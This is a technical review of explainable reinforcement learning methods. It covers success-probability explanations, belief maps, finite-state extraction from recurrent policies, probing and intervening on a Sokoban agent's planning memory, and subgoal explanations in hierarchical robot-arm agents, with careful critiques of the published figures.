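*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) adapts the formula to tasks with no final goal by replacing the final reward with the largest reward available in a single step. Ayala and colleagues applied it to Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots rows of alien ships. All nine of their agents learned to destroy all the ships. In the opening state, the Q-values of the six actions ranged from 6.85 to 7.15, which the formula converted to 67.8% to 68.8%. Ayala and colleagues note that such similar figures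 can hardly explain why the agent preferred one action over another.

It is also unclear what these percentages measure. They are consistent with the formula using 30 points as the largest reward, the value of a ship in the top row. But the game also has a bonus ship worth 200 points, and if the formula used that reward instead, the same agent would have about a 27% chance of "success".

### Do people like these explanations?

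Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, recruited 228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded those who finished in less than five minutes, which left 183. Each participant saw two robot actions in each of four scenarios: an island divided into cells, the six rooms, the sorting arm, and a real humanoid robot in a copy of the rooms.

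After each action, participants saw an explanation written as the robot's answer. Half of the explanations gave a reason for the action taken, and the other half compared it with an action the robot had not taken. The reason was either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 0 to 10, and their own expertise in machine learning on the same scale. The table shows the average usefulness ratings from the 84 people who rated their expertise 0 to 2 and the 22 who rated it 8 to 10.

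| Group | Explanation | Q-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Action taken | 1.38 | 7.25 |
| Non-experts | Comparison | 2.50 | 7.88 |
| Non-experts | All | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| Experts | Action taken | 7.41 | 8.58 |
| Experts | Comparison | 7.26 | 8.15 |
| Experts | All | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Non-experts found the probabilities far more useful than the other kind of explanation, and they preferred comparisons. The published significance tests compare each average with the midpoint of 5, not with the average for the other kind of explanation, but the non-experts' gap of more than five points leaves little doubt. The one-point gap among 22 experts is less certain.

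The ratings show that the explanations are plausible. They cannot show that the figures are right, and some of the figures in the survey appear to be wrong:

- The real robot's answer pairs a Q-value of 0.744 with a 95.8% chance of success, as an earlier demonstration with one user also did. With a final reward of 1, the formula gives 93.6%. It does reproduce the 89.7% given for a Q-value of 0.621, so one of the numbers in the first pair is probably a copying error.
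- For the sorting arm, the survey pairs a Q-value of 0.237 with 55.1%. With a total reward of 3, the formula gives 44.9%.
- In one of the island answers, the Q-value of −0.181 has lost its minus sign.
- The two island answers show the robot in different cells, but Cruz lists the same percentages as belonging to a single state of the original grid-world.

Participants could not have noticed most of this, because they only watched the robots and did not have to use the explanations. The researchers mention this limitation and propose to test comprehension and trust in later work.

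### Recording the expected future

A probability of success summarises the future in one number, but a user may also want to know what the agent expects to happen on the way to the goal. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate that about 70% of people's everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) similarly argues that good explanations of agents require some account of their objectives.

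Yau and colleagues make the agent record its expectations while it trains. For each state and action, the program learns a *belief map*, a table of how often the agent can expect to pass through every pair of state and action from then on. "Belief" here just means a stored prediction. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, the program also updates the matching map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)].

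H(s, a) is a whole table, and 1(s, a) is a table of the same size with a 1 at the current pair and 0 everywhere else. The action a\* is the one with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update works like Q-learning's, except that it adds up visits instead of rewards.

For the trained robot on the nine-cell floor, the map for going up from the start has four nonzero entries.

| Pair | Expected visits (discounted) | Reward | Product |
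|---|---|---|---|
| Start, up | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle left, up | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| Top left, right | 0.81 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| Top middle, right | 0.729 | +1 | 0.729 |

The products add up to 0.458, which is exactly the Q-value of going up. In general,

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] × r(x, u),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state x and an action u. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training, not just at the end. If both tables start at zero, the two sides are equal at first. Every later update uses the same learning rate, discount factor and next action on both sides, so they remain equal. The proof applies when the agent stores its values in a table and the reward depends only on the state and action.

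For such an agent, the belief map is a faithful explanation because it breaks the Q-value that decides the action into the expected visits that produced it. If the Q-value is wrong because the agent has learned something false, the map contains the same mistake. The logarithm has no comparable link to the chance of success.

### Why the Q-values are not enough afterwards

Going right from the start also has a Q-value of 0.458. Its belief map has the same four weights, but in the cells of the lower route, so the two maps share no entries even though the Q-values are identical. Yau and colleagues use a similar example, with two equally good routes, to prove that a method cannot in general recover an agent's expected future from its Q-values after training, because many different futures can produce the same Q-value.

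Despite the proof, there are ways to find out what the finished policy can be expected to do. Anyone with the trained agent and a simulator can run the agent and see where it goes. With a log of moves, a program could also freeze the Q-values and learn belief maps afterwards. Neither method can recover the predictions that built up the Q-values during training.

The difference matters when those predictions are wrong. In the card game blackjack, a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21 and loses by going over (going bust). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of experience. The weaker agent's map for drawing another card gave too much weight to going bust, which explains why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation would not reveal this mistaken prediction because it would show the real consequences of drawing a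 card.

### What belief maps show in practice

The well-trained blackjack agent had sensible maps. When it had a total of 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for drawing a card showed that it would keep drawing until its total was high. The map had a second peak at 20 because so many cards count as 10.

In another test, a taxi had to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. At first, its maps showed several routes on top of one another, including the way out and the way back. As the episode went on, they narrowed to a single shortest path. Subtracting one map from another also makes it possible to compare two actions. In one state, the two best actions led to different but equally good routes, which the Q-values alone could not have shown. In another, the worse action would have left the taxi stuck in the same state.

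In the third test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The team divided the continuous measurements of position, speed and angle into 162 combinations of ranges. The maps were more spread out than the path the cart took, probably because the agent could not tell exactly where it was within each combination.

Belief maps can be hard to interpret because they add up visits over time and lose their order. Discounting also makes the weights ambiguous, a problem similar to the one with the logarithm. With a discount factor of 0.9, a weight of 0.48 could mean a visit that is certain to happen in seven steps or a 48% chance of an immediate visit. A discount factor of 1 removes this ambiguity, and Yau and colleagues used it for blackjack and the pole. For the taxi that learned with a table, the main text gives 1 and the supplement 0.9, so it is unclear what the strength of a colour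 on those maps means.

The maps also take up far more space than any of the estimates of success, because each pair of state and action needs its own map with an entry for every pair. The nine-cell floor has 28 Q-values but 784 map entries. The taxi, with 500 states and six actions, would have 3,000 Q-values and 9 million map entries.

A neural network can approximate the maps, but the guarantee of consistency no longer holds because the networks start with random weights. The taxi maps from networks were similar but fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that such a map could lead someone to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and "correct" behaviour that was not at fault. They did not test whether people could understand the maps.

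### Later work on expected futures

A belief map contains the same quantity as the *successor representation*, which was introduced in 1993 as a way for an agent to reuse its learning when the rewards changed. Yau and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and say their contribution is the guarantee that a belief map matches the agent's own Q-values.

Researchers are still developing this approach, though mostly to help agents learn. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) writes a Q-value as the same sum of expected visits multiplied by rewards. *SR-Reward* (2025) tracks pairs of states and actions, as a belief map does, and notes that direct estimates become impractical as the number of pairs grows. Both papers replace individual states with a shorter list of learned features. This solves the size problem, but people can understand the result only if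 the features mean something to them. Yau and colleagues suggest using concepts people already know. For instance, a chess program could explain a move by saying that it expects to pin a piece later.

Successor representations also connect the two kinds of explanation. An episode reaches the goal at most once, so without discounting, the expected number of visits to the goal is the probability of success. A table of P-values is therefore one small part of an undiscounted belief map. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the moves that end an episode from other moves. With the same division, an explanation could give the chance of each possible ending and the route that leads there.

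There has been less progress on the explanations themselves. Saulières's survey includes only four works that explain an action by the probability of reaching some state. Two come from Cruz's group, and the others date from 2009 and 2011. The survey also includes a 2024 method by Towers and colleagues that trains an agent to predict each of its next several rewards. These predictions keep the order of events, which a belief map loses. On the nine-cell floor, they would show three small penalties followed by the reward for reaching the goal, but not which route the robot would take.

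## What does an agent store in its own internal memory?

A program keeps success counts and belief maps separately from the policy, so deleting them would not change what the agent does. Some agents also have an internal memory, which the policy network uses to choose actions. Agents need this memory when the current observation leaves out information that matters for that choice.

Suppose a robot has to cross a road with a signal lamp. A red flash means it must wait, a green flash means it may go, and the lamp stays dark between flashes. While the lamp is dark, the camera image is the same whichever color flashed last, so a policy that sees only the current image has to treat both cases alike, however long it trains. *Remember what you did?* (2026) found that in robot manipulation, the advantage of a policy with memory over one without grew as more of the situation was hidden.

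A *recurrent network* fills the gap by passing a list of numbers, the memory vector, from one time step to the next:

hₜ = δ(fₜ, hₜ₋₁)

aₜ = π(hₜ)

Here f stands for the features the network extracts from the observation, h for the memory vector and a for the action. The update δ and the action rule π are learned.

The vector is much harder to read than a log of episodes, where every entry has a known meaning and old entries stay unchanged. The vector has a fixed size, each step overwrites it, and training does not label its numbers. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) adds that a recurrent network has to select what to keep before it is clear which later decision will depend on it.

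### From a memory vector to a diagram

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) turns the memory of a trained agent into a *finite-state machine*. This is a diagram with a limited number of states, each with one action, and arrows that show the next state for each observation.

Researchers first run the agent and collect its memory vectors. Then they train a second network to compress each vector through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. The units in the narrow layer can only output −1, 0 or 1, so every vector becomes a short code. Another network does the same for the observation features. They insert both networks into the original agent, so that all information passes through the codes. If the agent then plays worse, they train it further to match its old action probabilities. Finally, they run it again and record every transition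 in a table.

Suppose the crossing robot's memory shrinks to codes of two numbers, and only three codes ever occur.

| Code | Action | Next code if dark | Next code if red | Next code if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | go | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | go | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | wait | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Two codes are equivalent if they have the same action and each observation takes both to the same code or to equivalent codes. The first two rows meet this condition, so merging them leaves a machine with two states.

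| State | If dark | If red | If green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | Wait | Go |
| Wait | Wait | Wait | Go |

After a flash, the next state is the same in both rows, so the robot does not need its memory. When the lamp is dark, the rows differ, and the action depends on what the robot has stored.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on tasks for which they already knew the correct machine. The method usually found that machine, but small errors in the codes could produce one with too many states. One task was to check that a string contained an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. With codes of 16 units, the method found a machine with exactly four states. With codes of eight units, the network was right 96% of the time and the machine had 115 states.

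The team then applied the method to six Atari games. The ranges below cover four choices of code length.

| Game | Codes before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging | Score with codes | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 | 100 |
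| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,820 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 | 773 |

The Freeway agent moves up at every step. In Bowling, the machine has a single observation, so the agent ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves. In Pong, the next state depends only on the observation, which suggests that the agent needs no memory. Koul and colleagues concluded that the other three agents use both memory and observations.

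In Breakout and Space Invaders, the version with codes loses part of the original behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the version with codes never presses it. The diagram therefore omits a rare action that almost half of the score depends on.

### What merging hides

The Pong result is odd because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so playing without memory should be difficult. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that merging states makes such machines misleading, because it combines states that have little in common. In Ms. Pac-Man, frames with and without a ghost nearby led to the same few merged states.

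Merging can create a dependence on observations. In Boxing, the unmerged machine had 1,274 states, none of which branched, so the agent played a fixed sequence of actions. After merging, the machine had 19 states, all of which branched on what was on the screen.

Gaps in the table are probably the cause. Suppose an agent always makes the moves go, wait, go, and sees images 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Each code is paired with only one image, so nothing in the table prevents the two "go" codes from merging. In the merged machine, the next move after "go" depends on the image, so the machine looks like a set of rules for reacting to images, even though the agent may only have been counting steps. This would also explain why the Pong agent seemed not to use memory.

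Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unmerged machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each unbranched run of states with one arrow, unroll loops that the agent passes through once, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. The remaining states are *decision points*, where the next step depends on the observation.

Some decision points still make no difference to the result. In Pong, one of them comes up once per round and leads into three loops. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent branches on that difference. A viewer might think that the agent is choosing a shot, because a map of the most influential pixels highlights the ball and the tips of the paddles.

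Pruning the machine reveals such cases. It removes the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most used branch instead. If the score holds up, the branch stays out. The table shows results for one code length per task.

| Task | Unmerged states | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Decision points after merging instead |
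|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |

All seven Atari agents in the study could play just as well without input from the screen, because the games were deterministic and the same moves always had the same results. In CartPole, which starts from a random position, two understandable decision points remained. The agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right.

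Pruning shows what the agent's score depends on, which can differ from what the network does. The Pong agent branched on odd and even rounds, although this did not improve its score. The method also works less well when games are more random. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different episodes produced mostly separate sets of states, and Danesh and colleagues could not reduce them to a readable diagram.

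### Reading planned moves from memory

Researchers have since tried to interpret the vector without reducing it to a diagram. Much of this work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the entire board and has nothing hidden to remember, but its memory is still useful for holding a plan while the network works on it.

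The agent has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on these numbers. Linear probes are very simple models that try to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off a given square, with "never" as a fifth option. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square.

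For each option k, the probe multiplies each number in the square's memory g by the matching weight in a learned list wₖ and adds up the products. It predicts the option with the highest total. For example, if the memory is (0.5, 1) and the weights are (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "never", the totals are 0.5 and 1, so the probe predicts "never".

The probes did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation, even though the board had not changed.

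### Why a prediction is not enough

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so we have to change the agent's memory to find out which parts of it matter. In the crossing robot's code, the second number is 1 right after a green flash and 0 otherwise. A probe could use this number to tell perfectly whether the lamp has just flashed green. But changing (1, 1) to (1, 0) has no effect on the robot, because the two codes have the same action and the same successors. Changing (1, 0) to (−1, 0), however, makes the robot stop.

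Bush and colleagues did this with the Sokoban agent. They added a probe's weights to the memory of a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

In the example with two numbers, adding the weights for "up" changes the memory to (1.5, 1), and the probe now predicts "up". The experiment then tests whether the agent also acts accordingly.

The team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

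| Layer | Agent takes long route: probe weights | Agent: random weights | Box takes long route: probe weights | Box: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random weights also sent the agent the long way in about three levels out of ten. Disturbing the memory is therefore sometimes enough to change the route, so the evidence is the difference between the columns. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route before the agent had walked it.

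Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on difficult levels not designed for the test. They changed the memory by the smallest amount needed to raise a probe's total to a chosen value, then checked whether the next action changed to match. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions and has a maximum of 100.

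| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of the four probes predict reasonably well but have almost no influence on what the agent does. The fourth, the box probe, can predict pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and altering its predictions often alters the pushes. The success rate of these interventions rises to 82.5% if an intervention counts as successful when any of the three other directions works.

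However, a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The team changed only one square at a time and left the rest of the plan in place, which made the memory inconsistent. An edit can also produce a combination that never occurs in normal play. For the crossing robot, (−1, 1) would be such a combination, and the table doesn't show what the robot would do. When the team stopped intervening, the Sokoban agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

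The decoded plan also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. The circles seem to give the network time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was less accurate than usual when such a circle began and improved faster than usual while it lasted. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

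### The parts that hold the plan

The same group later read the memory more directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square, taken across the whole board. The group labelled 59 of them *path channels*. One of these might be active on every square from which a box will move right.

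To test the labels, the team erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so the team repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the drop was still 41.3 points.

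Directly setting the agent's movement channels changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for the earlier probe. According to the team, the probe did worse because it also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. For boxes, the two methods were close, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

The network's weights show how the plan forms. Activity starts next to boxes and targets and spreads square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

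Researchers disagree about how much this resembles a deliberate choice between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gives each plan a value and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. A year later, they compared the activity in the path channels to a Q-value. The one large difference is that this activity does not fall as a route gets longer, even though longer routes earn less. The agent still prefers short routes because they connect first. The group could not interpret 21 of the channels, so their account of the network is incomplete.

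### Memory in transformer agents

A transformer keeps a list of past entries instead of fitting everything into a single vector. Its *attention heads* are components that give each entry a weight and draw mostly on the entries with the highest weights. The robot policy in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) stores between 192 and 3,840 entries per episode and selects eight of them at each step. This makes its memory more like a log, since a person can look up which eight entries the network retrieved.

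In a very small transformer, researchers can work out exactly what each attention head does. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that searches for a goal in a branching tree. The agent observes only its current position and whether it is at a dead end, and it receives a reward only at the goal. One head looks up which branches the agent has already tried from its current position and makes it less likely to choose them again. The other sends the agent back up the tree when it reaches a dead end. The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning produces this division of labour, and that an agent trained on trees one and two levels deep can also search deeper ones. The proof covers a simplified transformer with two heads, so it does not show that large models work this way.

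Studying memory in larger models requires interventions, such as switching off parts of the model. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) identified the attention heads in language-model agents that seemed to retrieve useful memories. Switching off these heads removed most of the benefit of memory, while switching off random heads had little effect.

An agent can also store information outside its network. Strauss and colleagues gave transformer agents a task that required remembering a cue, and the agents solved it even though they could see only the last three or five entries. Some agents waited for a time that depended on the cue. Others kept turning to the right and back if they had seen a particular cue, so that their latest observations always revealed it. Examining only the network's stored entries from the start of the episode would not reveal this memory.

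Interventions on memory also need a stricter control than random changes. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In one simulated task, the robot had to remember a colour, and its memory held records from an earlier attempt. Repeating the runs with the memory unchanged altered none of 388 outcomes. Changing the stored numbers by the smallest amount a computer can represent altered 11.9% of outcomes, although some of this effect may come from the procedure for inserting altered records, which was not used in the repeated runs. Swapping in records with a different colour had no clear effect beyond that of swapping in other records with the same colour. The outcomes were sensitive to the memory, but the test gave no evidence that the robot was using the colour. The robot was also choosing little better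 than chance, so there may have been little use of the colour to detect.

In another test by Luo and colleagues, a robot saw which drawer held an object and later had to choose between closed drawers. Its success rate was 74.3% with memory and 39.1% without. In a separate check of 401 such cases, the robot's decisions changed when the researchers altered the stored location but never after the other replacements. A hand-written script read those records, so this result does not carry over to memories that a network has learned.

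## How do subgoals explain the movements of a robot arm?

Finding a plan in a network's internal memory requires probes and many interventions. A layered agent needs less decoding because its high-level policy outputs each subgoal directly, such as the spot on a table where a box should go next. This is especially useful for robot arms, whose individual actions mean little to an observer.

### Two hundred numbers for one push

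*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced several of the standard test tasks for simulated robots. In FetchPush, an arm with seven joints pushes a box to a marked spot on a table. In FetchPickAndPlace, the spot may be in the air, so the arm has to grasp the box. Each action in these two tasks consists of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close its fingers. The agent picks a new action 25 times a second for 50 steps, so a two-second episode requires 200 numbers. The Shadow Hand, a simulated humanlike hand that turns a block in its palm, needs 20 joint positions per action, or 2,000 numbers in a four-second episode.

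A single action can look like a mistake. If the box has to go right and the gripper is on its right, the gripper must first move left to get behind the box. Someone who sees only "3 cm left" may think the robot is going the wrong way. Q-values don't help much either. The reward is −1 at every step until the box is within 5 cm of its target, and 0 once it is there, so a Q-value mostly reflects how long the task will take.

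*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the two policies of a layered agent as

g ~ π_H(g | s)

a ~ π_L(a | s, g),

where H and L mark the high-level and low-level policies, s is the state, g the subgoal and a the action. The subgoal is an input to every movement, so it is a promising place to look for a reason. Researchers mostly developed layered agents to perform better, not to explain themselves. Saulières lists 20 works on such policies, of which 12 focus on interpretability.

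### Learning from missed targets

An untrained arm almost never brings the box to its target by accident, so nearly every step earns −1 and the agent can't tell good actions from bad ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solves this by storing each episode again with a different goal, chosen from the places the box actually reached. If the arm was supposed to push the box 30 cm but moved it only 8 cm, the agent can still learn from the episode as a successful 8 cm push. This works because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the box responds, and because the program can recalculate the reward for any goal.

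The team combined hindsight replay with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains two networks: an *actor*, which outputs the action, and a *critic*, which estimates that action's Q-value. DDPG alone could not solve any of three tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), but it solved all three almost perfectly once hindsight replay was added.

### Dot-to-Dot

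*Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) adds a high-level policy to this method and presents the result as an explainable robot. The program divides each episode into stages. At the start of a stage, the high-level policy proposes a position or orientation for the object, and the low-level policy has a fixed number of steps to move the object into it. The next stage then begins, whether or not the low-level policy has succeeded.

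Early in training, each subgoal is the object's current position plus random noise, so the low-level policy gets nearby targets that it has some chance of reaching. The high-level network gradually takes over the choice of subgoals. The last subgoal always equals the final goal, because training proved inefficient when the agent never tried to reach the final goal.

Suppose the target is 30 cm to the right of the box and an episode has three stages. The table gives positions in centimetres from the starting point.

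| Stage | Box starts at | Subgoal | Box ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 30 (final goal) | 22 |

With a tolerance of 5 cm, the box misses all three subgoals. Hindsight replay can still turn stage 2 into two training examples. For the low-level policy, the program replaces the subgoal of 10 with 16, so the recorded movements become an example of how to push the box from 2 to 16. For the high-level policy, it keeps the subgoal and replaces the final goal. The record "box at 2, subgoal 10, goal 30" becomes "box at 2, subgoal 10, goal 16", which counts as a success.

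The second lesson teaches the high-level policy to set a subgoal of 10 when the box needs to reach 16. The subgoal is therefore an instruction that gets the box to the right place, not a prediction of where the box will stop. If the low-level policy regularly pushed the box 6 cm too far, a well-trained high-level policy would set subgoals 6 cm short, and anyone who read the displayed subgoal as a prediction would be wrong by 6 cm each time. The gap should shrink as the low-level policy becomes more accurate, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will disappear.

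Plappert and colleagues had suggested a different kind of replay for layered agents, which also replaces the subgoal with the place the object reached. In the example, the high-level record would contain a subgoal of 16. This would tie subgoals more closely to real outcomes, although they warned that the method was not very principled and could make training unstable.

### Results on the arm and the hand

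Beyret and colleagues trained Dot-to-Dot and two baselines on both Fetch tasks, with five random seeds each. DDPG alone did not learn either task in the time allowed. Dot-to-Dot learned slightly more slowly than DDPG plus hindsight replay on FetchPush and slightly faster on the harder FetchPickAndPlace. The subgoals therefore added little or no training time.

The table is small, so the team showed episodes with one intermediate subgoal. In the published frames, that subgoal is about halfway between the box and its target, and the arm brings the box there before continuing. For the Shadow Hand, the hardest of the three tasks, the paper shows frames from an episode but no success rates, so it does not establish how reliably the method works there.

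In FetchPush, the trained policy places its subgoals on the tabletop, although the algorithm also allows positions in the air or inside the table. Beyret and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has learned something about its environment, since episodes with impossible subgoals earn very little. But the policy also started at the tabletop, because its early subgoals are scattered around a box that sits on the table. Hindsight replay also weakens the penalty for impossible subgoals, because an episode with a subgoal inside the table counts as a success once the program replaces the final goal with wherever the box ended up.

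### A map of subgoal values

The main evidence for interpretability is a heatmap. Beyret and colleagues placed the box and its target at opposite corners of the FetchPush table and divided the tabletop into a grid. For each grid point, they calculated

Q(o, sg, g),

the critic's estimate of the reward from choosing subgoal sg, given the observation o and the final goal g. They then coloured the table from above according to these values.

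After one round of training, the values were nearly the same everywhere but slightly higher near the target. The team thinks this is because subgoals close to the target are the first to produce successful episodes. By the end of training, the values covered a much wider range and peaked in the middle of the table, between the box and the target. The team concludes that the agent has learned a good representation of its environment and a notion of distance, including the effects of friction.

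The heatmap shows that the trained critic distinguishes good subgoals from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence about friction and distance. Stopping halfway along a straight push does not shorten the route, so the peak probably reflects the abilities of the low-level policy, which learned from nearby subgoals and has limited time in each stage. One arrangement of box and target is not enough to separate these explanations. A better test would be to make the table more slippery, or move the target closer, and check whether the peak shifts as expected.

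The map may also differ from the agent's choice, because the critic produces the map's values but in DDPG the actor outputs the subgoal. Training pushes the actor towards the critic's highest value without ensuring that it gets there. Beyret and colleagues say that the subgoal will be the highest point on the map, which they could have checked by marking the actor's choice on it. By contrast, *GHOST* (2026), a layered method for robot manipulation that learns by imitation, predicts where the gripper should go in three dimensions and passes this to an image-based policy as a heatmap. A person looking at that heatmap therefore sees part of the policy's actual input.

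The FetchPush map is easy to read because the box stays on the table, so the map has only two dimensions. With 20 grid points per dimension, it needs 400 values. FetchPickAndPlace adds height, which raises the number to 8,000. An object in the hand can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so a full map of positions and orientations would need 64 million values. A program could show a two-dimensional slice, but someone would have to choose which slice, and the best subgoal might lie outside it. Beyret and colleagues acknowledge that even single subgoals are harder to judge in the hand task.

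Dot-to-Dot's central claim is that humans can easily understand the agent's representation, but the paper includes no tests with people. It also leaves real robots to future work. The earlier experiments with hindsight replay suggest that transferring the method to a real robot could be difficult. When Andrychowicz and colleagues ran their pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, it succeeded in only two of five trials because it could not cope with small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five. Dot-to-Dot also gets exact positions from the simulator, so camera errors could affect its subgoals as well as its movements.

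### When the object misses the subgoal

In the published Shadow Hand episode, the hand starts turning the block towards the first subgoal but runs out of time. The program then switches to the final goal, which the hand reaches. Beyret and colleagues argue that the subgoal was still useful because one face of the block was already in the right place. But the low-level policy receives the final goal in the last stage anyway, and the paper does not show what happens from the same start without the subgoal. The displayed orientation is also a poor guide to what an observer sees next, because the block does not reach it before the switch.

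Missed subgoals are a general problem in layered agents. According to *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), hindsight replay at the high level makes the problem worse because it counts failures as successes, so the agent keeps choosing subgoals it cannot reach. The paper's method rewards the high-level policy only when the agent reaches the chosen subgoal. After a miss, it ends the episode without further reward, but also stores a record that credits the last waypoint the agent reached.

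This should make displayed subgoals more reliable, but it can make them less informative. In simple tasks with one goal, the trained agent often chooses the final goal as its only subgoal, and an observer already knows that goal. In that case, the waypoints that the low-level policy follows would be a better explanation.

An agent may also drop a subgoal that it could have reached. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents that use the same pair of policies in a grid. One completes each subgoal before choosing another, and the other chooses again at every step. Both normally need 12 steps to reach the goal. If a certain chance event occurs, the agent that chooses at every step needs only 10, while the other still needs 12. The more flexible agent is better at the task but harder to follow, because the subgoal displayed at one step may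 be replaced at the next.

A robot could give people a more accurate picture by reporting its past results along with its subgoal, for example that the box reached 80 of the last 100 subgoals and stopped 3 cm away on average. Estimating the chance of success at each stage would also help.

### Splitting a reward into reasons

A subgoal shows where the object should go next, but not why. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of layered reinforcement learning, methods that select subgoals from recorded data give little insight into why they choose particular states, and this is an open problem.

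*Reward decomposition* offers reasons in terms of the rewards that the designer set. Milani and colleagues place it in the same category as Dot-to-Dot's heatmap, since both present Q-values in a more understandable form. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and learn a separate Q-value for each type c:

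R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

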